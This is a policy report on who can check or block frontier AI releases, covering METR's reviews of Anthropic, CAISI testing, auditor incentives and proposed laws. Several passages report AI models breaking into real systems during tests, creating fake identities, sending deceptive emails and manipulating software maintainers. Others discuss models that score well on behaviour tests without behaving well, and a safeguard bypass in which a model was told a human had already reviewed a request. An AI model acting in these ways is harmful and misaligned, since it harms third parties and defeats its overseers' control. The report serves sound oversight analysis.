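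None of the four layers obliges a company to hold a model back. The committee must ensure that problems get fixed, which could be read as a duty to fix them before launch, but the text doesn't specify that order. It also leaves important terms undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not settle who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can verify the gap in the text. "Independent committee" has a similar problem, since shareholders elect directors and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta.

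The accord states no consequences for a company that breaks its promise (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026) and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes the day's terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

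A company that breaks its promise might still face action under general law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when firms broke their own published privacy policies. Investors can sue over misleading statements. But a prosecutor would need a promise definite enough to break, and a company that had hired an auditor and named a committee could plausibly say it had kept this one. A president who wants the firms to regulate themselves is also unlikely to press for a case. The surest way to give these duties consequences is to make them compulsory, as bills before the Senate would do for some of them.

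The accord adds least for companies that had already gone further. Before Brockman signed it, OpenAI was already obliged to two attorneys general to have a committee that can halt a release. For a company with no external auditor and no such committee, the accord at least gives journalists and employees a list to check it against. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Whether the board matters will depend on who appoints its members and whether they can delay anything.

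### What Meta lets its Oversight Board decide

Outside AI, Meta has let outsiders make binding decisions and has complied with them for years. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020, reviews decisions to remove or keep individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the board through a trust, which started with $130 million, and cannot take the money back. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members.

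When Meta's Oversight Board rules on a post, Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. When the board recommends a change of policy, Meta only has to respond publicly, normally within 60 days. In 2023, for example, Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, streamed a speech on Facebook threatening opponents with violence, and Meta left the video up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to take it down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

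The board's record on recommendations is better than that case suggests. By its own count, it had made more than 300 by December 2025, and Meta had implemented about 75 per cent of them, a high share for non-binding advice. But the count gives a change in the wording of a notice the same weight as a change in what people may say, and the board may learn to recommend only what Meta is likely to accept. In January 2025 Meta made some of its largest policy changes since the board began work, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later the board objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily, with no public sign that it had first examined their effects on human rights.

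Meta gave the Oversight Board the final say over individual posts, where mistakes do the company little harm and are easy to reverse, but kept control of general rules. Releasing a model is much closer to setting a general rule. An AI company that copied this arrangement would let outsiders decide whether to reinstate a banned user but would itself decide whether to publish a model's weights. The useful part to copy is Meta's duty to reply to the board's recommendations. Kolter's committee has more formal power than the Oversight Board, but the public knows far more about what the Oversight Board asked for and what it got.

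### An advisory board that delayed two papers on bird flu

The closest precedent for an irreversible release comes from biology. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel of experts that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, but it cannot give orders. The health secretary appoints its members, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, runs the board's office.

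In the autumn of 2011 the government asked the board to examine two unpublished, NIH-funded studies of H5N1 influenza. A team in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and a team in Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members thought misuse could do enough harm to override the usual presumption in favour of publishing. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December.

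The journals had no legal duty to follow it, but they delayed publishing the papers. In January 2012 flu researchers, including both teams, suspended this line of work for 60 days. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization, made up largely of flu specialists, favored publishing the papers in full after a further delay. The plan to withhold details also depended on getting them to the scientists and health officials who needed them, and nobody had found a workable way to do that.

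On 30 March the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish the Wisconsin paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish the Rotterdam one. The majority thought the revised papers did not seem to offer anything that would immediately enable misuse. It also thought the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that international cooperation on influenza depends on sharing data. The papers came out in May and June.

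One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that the agenda and choice of speakers at the March meeting were designed to produce that result. If he was right, an agency with a stake in the research had steered the body judging it. If the letter had not reached the press, outsiders would have known only how the members voted.

Even so, the NSABB had more effect on a release than any of the AI bodies is known to have had. Although it had no power to enforce its advice, it held up two papers for months and got better versions of them. It could change its mind only because it had first advised withholding information. But it got involved very late, after the teams had finished the experiments and one of the researchers had described the results at a conference.

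An AI company can give selected defenders hosted access to a model without publishing its weights. Those journals had no such middle option and could only print a method or withhold it. A board that advises against publishing weights is therefore asking for less than the NSABB did, and a company has less excuse for ignoring it.

### Are these bodies only cover?

Many critics think companies set up such bodies to avoid regulation. Bode (2026), in *Trump's New 'AI Guardrails' Are Worthless Gibberish*, argues that the White House accord is meant to create the impression that these companies can responsibly regulate themselves. Voters who hear of independent auditors and board committees may assume the problem is being handled, and legislators who would rather not act can cite these checks as a reason. Trump praised the accord while resisting new safety rules, which fits this account. It is harder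 to show that Congress would have passed a law without the accord.

Defenders of these bodies can answer that, unlike a company acting alone, even a weak one has minutes and members with duties, who can resign and say why. American company law partly supports this argument. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, to go ahead after contaminated products had caused three deaths. According to the complaint, the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Directors can also be liable if they knowingly ignore a clear warning. A committee that receives an auditor's report on a dangerous model therefore cannot easily deny responsibility for the problem, and the report will be in the files if a court asks for them.

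This benefit may make a board committee worth having even if it has no veto. But it comes slowly, because the files become available after the harm, when the weights have been public for a year or two. The shareholder in a case like Blue Bell's also sues on behalf of the company, so any damages go to the company and not to the people who were hurt, such as patients whose clinic goes offline.

Resignation is quicker. Acquisti's withdrawal took one message and helped end Google's council within the week. But resignation works only if people are free to explain why they left, and they aren't always. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Somebody also has to notice the resignation, and the public learns nothing if a trustee leaves Anthropic's trust citing only other commitments.

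So the defence holds for a body that the public can observe. The Oversight Board meets that standard because it publishes its rulings and Meta's answers. The NSABB met it because its recommendation, the votes and a member's complaint all became public. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee mostly do not meet it. Either could easily become more observable by publishing, once a year, how many releases it had reviewed and how many it had delayed, changed or advised against. These figures would not reveal how to misuse a model. If OpenAI's committee has been doing its job, they would also be the best evidence of that.

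## What do independent evaluators and auditors add?

A trustee or committee member relies mostly on what the company tells them. Outsiders who examine the model or the company's records can learn more, and the six companies that signed the White House accord promised to give some outsiders access.

An evaluator tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. An auditor checks whether a company kept its own rules. A lapse at Anthropic shows why the difference matters. The company has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. An evaluator who attacked the public product would have found the classifiers working, while an auditor who asked for proof that they covered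 all traffic might have found the gap. But an auditor can also pass a company that follows a weak policy.

Some evaluators think auditing has come too early. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Training may also have taught models to do well on tests of good behaviour without making them behave well elsewhere. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to investigate the risks directly and publish as much of the evidence as they can. That seems right for loss of control, where there are no settled methods. But an auditor could already check whether a filter ran on a given set of chats.

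### An outside review, from contract to publication

Cotra works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. METR published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026.

Anthropic chose METR as an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access", named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but it decides who qualifies. In an older post, METR said that whether it would carry out audits depended partly on companies' willingness to work with it and give it access.

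The contract determines what an evaluator may publish. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports to the company for approval. In a pilot with several developers, the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review of the company or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

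Under the different terms set for November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right is valuable because it lets METR tell readers when the case they are reading is incomplete.

Access varied just as much. For the October review, METR relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and described its work as relatively lightweight. For the November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026), but they did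 not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. A company could use that split to support its claim that it takes safety seriously, and outsiders cannot easily estimate it.

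These reviews came too late to do much to hold back a release. Anthropic published the risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, and METR's reviews of it came out on 20 October and 5 November. METR does test some models before launch. Its *Updates* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also advised OpenAI on the safety experiments for gpt-oss, but it didn't publish its account of that advice and OpenAI's follow-up until 23 October 2025, more than two months after the weights were released. By then, anyone who thought OpenAI had ignored a good recommendation could no longer do anything about the release.

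After publication, the company decides what to do. METR could criticise Anthropic, but it could not delay a launch, stop a training run or make the company fix anything.

### What METR concluded

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

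METR agreed, but that fact alone leaves out an important limitation. If the models are safe because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, that reason weakens with each more capable model. The private version of the report also contained examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers about this only because it had seen both versions.

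In its November work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

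These estimates bear on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The public version of the August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was not false. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

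METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after that review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic had its own data and might have made it anyway.

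### The evidence that Parliament could not see

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for anyone deciding how urgently to legislate, and it is among the hardest to check.

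On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that a reason for keeping material from the public does not rule out showing it to a committee in private.

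Byrne has the stronger argument, because Anthropic had already shown the material to an unelected nonprofit. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is still serious, since a published method for speeding up AI research could make every competitor faster. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely, and Anthropic could fairly ask how the committee would protect the document. These risks are a reason to agree on a secure reading room, as governments do for other secrets.

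Even a heavily redacted assessment can be better than none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and urged the US Congress to subpoena the rest. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily may stop inviting them if outsiders demand everything at once.

METR's reviews have had some effect inside Anthropic. When METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found the section's conclusion unsupported. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Preparing material for outside reviewers can also reveal mistakes before the reviewers read it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about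 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, which found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

All of this improved what Anthropic knew or told the public. There is no public sign that a METR review has delayed a release.

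### Can an evaluator be independent of a company that chose it?

In September Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, lacks meaningful independence, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges adds that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks suspiciously like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

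Part of this criticism rests on METR's own disclosures. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR's staff from reviewing Anthropic.

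METR is more financially independent of AI companies than most auditors are. It is funded by donors and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Anthropic's strongest leverage over METR is therefore its control of access to the company. METR acknowledged in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

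Cotra's partial answer to the problem of friendly evaluators is that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent and tough. This protection is weakest when a company redacts most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in November.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors. State rules required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution board. A factory that disliked an honest auditor could hire a different one the next year.

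Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the sites, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

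Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Factories under those rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

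The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central pool or the repeat measurements. It does show that the auditors had been able to measure pollution correctly under the old system, which gave them a reason not to.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The factory | A random draw | Anthropic |
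| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free model access |
| Who checks the checker? | Nobody, as a matter of routine | Staff who repeat some of the measurements | Readers, as far as the redactions allow |
| Who can act on a bad finding? | The pollution board | The pollution board | Anthropic |

### How far the experiment carries over to AI

The lesson about payment matters less for METR, which Anthropic does not pay, than for commercial assessors that want their contracts renewed, but the lesson about choice applies to both.

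Random assignment works best with many companies and many auditors. The United States has perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, and few organisations could evaluate them well. With three qualified evaluators, each would return to the same company every few years, and the company could easily guess who might come next. Each evaluator would also learn the secrets of several rival companies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held every developer's secrets would attract more determined thieves.

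Testing can itself do damage. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. This is a reason to prefer a few very careful evaluators to a large pool, though having only a few makes a lottery harder to run.

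Measurement is also harder. Two engineers who sample the same chimney correctly should get similar results, and the law sets a limit on emissions. By contrast, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices that honest analysts could defend. It would be hard for anyone, including the company, to prove that an evaluator who reports 1.3 is biased.

The repeat measurements carry over best to AI evaluation. A second team could analyse the same transcripts and data as METR without seeing its conclusions, then publish where the two disagreed. This needs only two competent organisations, and it would discourage either from slanting a finding in the company's favour.

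Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator, the pollution board, which could order them to close. An honest report that reached the board was therefore a threat to the owner. By contrast, Anthropic receives METR's findings about itself and decides what to do about them. Better auditors would make those findings more reliable, but there would still be no regulator with the power to act on them.

### What the law requires companies to publish and check

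California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A frontier model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

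The law allows companies to redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A company that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the published version with the full text, much as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

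SB 53 does not require companies to hire an auditor. Earlier drafts included independent audits, but legislators removed them before the bill passed. A developer must disclose what role outside evaluators played, but can comply by disclosing that they played none. The contractor chats show the weakness of this arrangement, since a company can break its own rules for eleven months if nobody outside it is responsible for checking.

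New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, but with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban but kept the disclosure rules.

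Illinois's SB 315 fills the gap that California left by requiring an independent audit of whether a company followed its published framework. The audit's value will depend on who selects the auditor. A developer that can hire a lenient firm, and replace a strict one the following year, is in the same position as a Gujarat factory under the old rules.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further. Its November 2026 revisions would let the government assign evaluators to developers and order corrections. Companies could no longer choose their own evaluators, which would remove much of the pressure on evaluators to please them. A regulator could also enforce the findings, as in Gujarat. Companies can object that officials might choose evaluators for political reasons or order changes without understanding them. Drawing evaluators at random from a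 published list of qualified candidates and allowing quick appeals would address much of that concern. For open-weight models, any correction order would also have to come before the weights are published.

Suppose the government assigns an evaluator to the company with the flaw-finding model. The evaluator reports that the model, without its filter, can break into the booking systems of three clinics in ten, and that clinics with access to the model can repair most of the weaknesses within two months. The company, the clinics and a security researcher may all trust those figures and still disagree about publishing the weights, because they disagree about how much danger patients should bear so that others can have the model. The evaluator has no special authority to settle that disagreement, but its findings give a legislature or regulator that does have this authority something to rely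 on besides the company's word.

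## Does government testing before release take the decision out of the company's hands?

Government testing does not take the decision out of the company's hands in the United States. Government scientists test many frontier models before launch, but the company may launch a model regardless of what they find. Several proposals in Washington would change that, though they differ in who could refuse a release and whether the company or the government would have to go to court over it.

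Unlike company trusts, board committees and hired evaluators, a government is run by people whom voters can remove. This gives citizens who disagree with a release decision some reason to accept it. People abroad have less reason, since they cannot vote in that country but must live with whatever its government lets companies release.

### Forty evaluations and no veto

The main US testing body is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with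 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the number of developers with agreements to five, and Meta was not among them.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testing that version shows what the model could do without them, which is what matters for an open-weight release. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments with evaluators from across government, which a nonprofit such as METR cannot easily match.

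Government testing has led Anthropic to fix weaknesses in its safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI's earlier work with the company uncovered ways around them, such as telling the model that a human had already reviewed a request. But NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of CAISI's 40 evaluations that delayed a release or changed its terms, which would be a far better measure of CAISI's influence than the total.

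CAISI has no power to compel anyone, and no statute makes it permanent. It is independent of the companies in that they do not appoint its director, but it is still subject to political pressure. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic shares to become director and held the job for four days. White House officials, who were in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, had objected to Burns's ties to the company.

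### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after pulling an earlier version at the last minute in May. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes a split among the people around Trump. Former AI adviser David Sacks wanted little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on the most advanced models, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily. The signed order is closest to Wiles's position.

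Its third section deals with releases. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 3(a) instructs officials to develop classified benchmarks (standard tests) of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The clause concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a published test of attack skills could guide attackers, and a developer could train a model to score just under a published threshold. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA set a sensible threshold.

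Under Section 3(b), a developer that chooses to take part may ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside organisations get the model, which could be well before the public does. The order also gives officials some influence over who gets early access, a choice Anthropic made alone when it picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. Elsewhere, the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. If they do, a small clinic's access would no longer depend on a company thinking to include it.

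Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits to develop or release a model. An official who finds in those 30 days that a model can shut down hospitals may tell the company and the president, but cannot use the order to stop the launch.

However, the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 says the order does not affect the powers that agencies hold under other laws, and ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two of Anthropic's models. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that thought officials had applied the order to it unfairly could not rely on the order in a lawsuit.

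The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much institutional machinery it builds. Once the NSA has a threshold and a testing routine, Congress could make the review compulsory with only a short clause.

### The framework that the White House kept private

The order left the practical rules to a framework that officials had to finish within 60 days, by 1 August according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* explained that the administration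 does not have to "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it is unclassified.

The next day, officials went through the document with a group of large AI companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those who attended agreed to the arrangement. Outsiders know about the document's contents only through people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from across the administration run the review. During the review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access.

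That last rule is a real advance because companies use unreleased models internally for weeks or months, and those models can do damage before launch. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This lets testers examine nearly the same model the public will get, but any serious problems they find will surface close to launch, when they are hardest to act on.

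The framework's worst defect is that it excludes open-weight models, the only ones a company cannot withdraw after release. Officials cannot control weights that are already public, and the open models that worry Washington most come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them. Neither reason for the exclusion applies to an American company that has not yet published its weights. Nolan found that even firms working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and some feared that customers would move to closed models that had the government's apparent approval.

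People who otherwise agree on little criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that people can see and question. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the public cannot assess the benchmarks or see which organisations helped shape the framework.

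Thierer's and Ibrahim's complaints both arise because the rules are unpublished. Without the text, a small developer cannot tell whether officials gave a larger rival an easier review, and a hospital cannot tell whether anyone tested for the attacks it fears. The White House could publish the rules and keep the benchmarks secret, and its official gave no security reason for refusing. A well-informed review that has no power over a release and gives no public reasons can add little to the release's legitimacy.

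### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is a research body inside a government department and, like CAISI, relies on companies to let it test their models. It cannot delay a launch, but it does publish some uncomfortable results. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, so it was partly at fault, and it is now building tighter network controls. Nolan's account of this is far more informative than anything public about an individual review under the American framework.

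The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, though they apply mainly after launch. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release them. The Commission can demand access to a model, test it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This can end access to a hosted model, but recalling an open-weight model removes only the official download page, not the copies people have already downloaded. A company can also launch only outside the EU, in which case Europeans lose the product but can still be attacked by people elsewhere who use it.

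### Who could say no under the American proposals

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order, proposes mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a launch. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, for instance because it was short of staff, the developer could launch without penalty.

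OpenAI also writes that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company. But its design still leaves each release to one company, though that company would be better informed and the public would be watching. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that takes its title from OpenAI's paper, concludes that "mandatory" in this design comes close to "advisory". Khan thinks disclosure and later lawsuits would be adequate for most harms, but a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. The missed-deadline rule also means that the system constrains companies least when the testers are most overloaded. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead trigger a short extension.

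A bill from Senator Mark Warner would give the government 45 days' access, compared with 30 under the order. A Republican objection blocked it in the Senate on 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Anthropic's position changed during the year. In a June essay, Amodei called for a government agency, modeled on aircraft certification, that could block or pull dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The accompanying Advanced AI Framework from Anthropic (2026) is more tentative and gives legislators a set of options. An agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was not independent or qualified, if the evaluator lacked time or access,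 or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

The fourth situation concerns models "as deployed", and the developer's report on a new model is due at deployment. If these terms are read literally, the agency would often learn of the danger only at launch, and its ban would come in time only for the next model. That delay is tolerable for hosted access, but for open weights, legislators would have to require the assessment before publication.

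In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before blocking a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

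The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of letting the release proceed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves, that the department could never set standards for them, and that states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk either. The draft might therefore make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Hashim does think the draft has good provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

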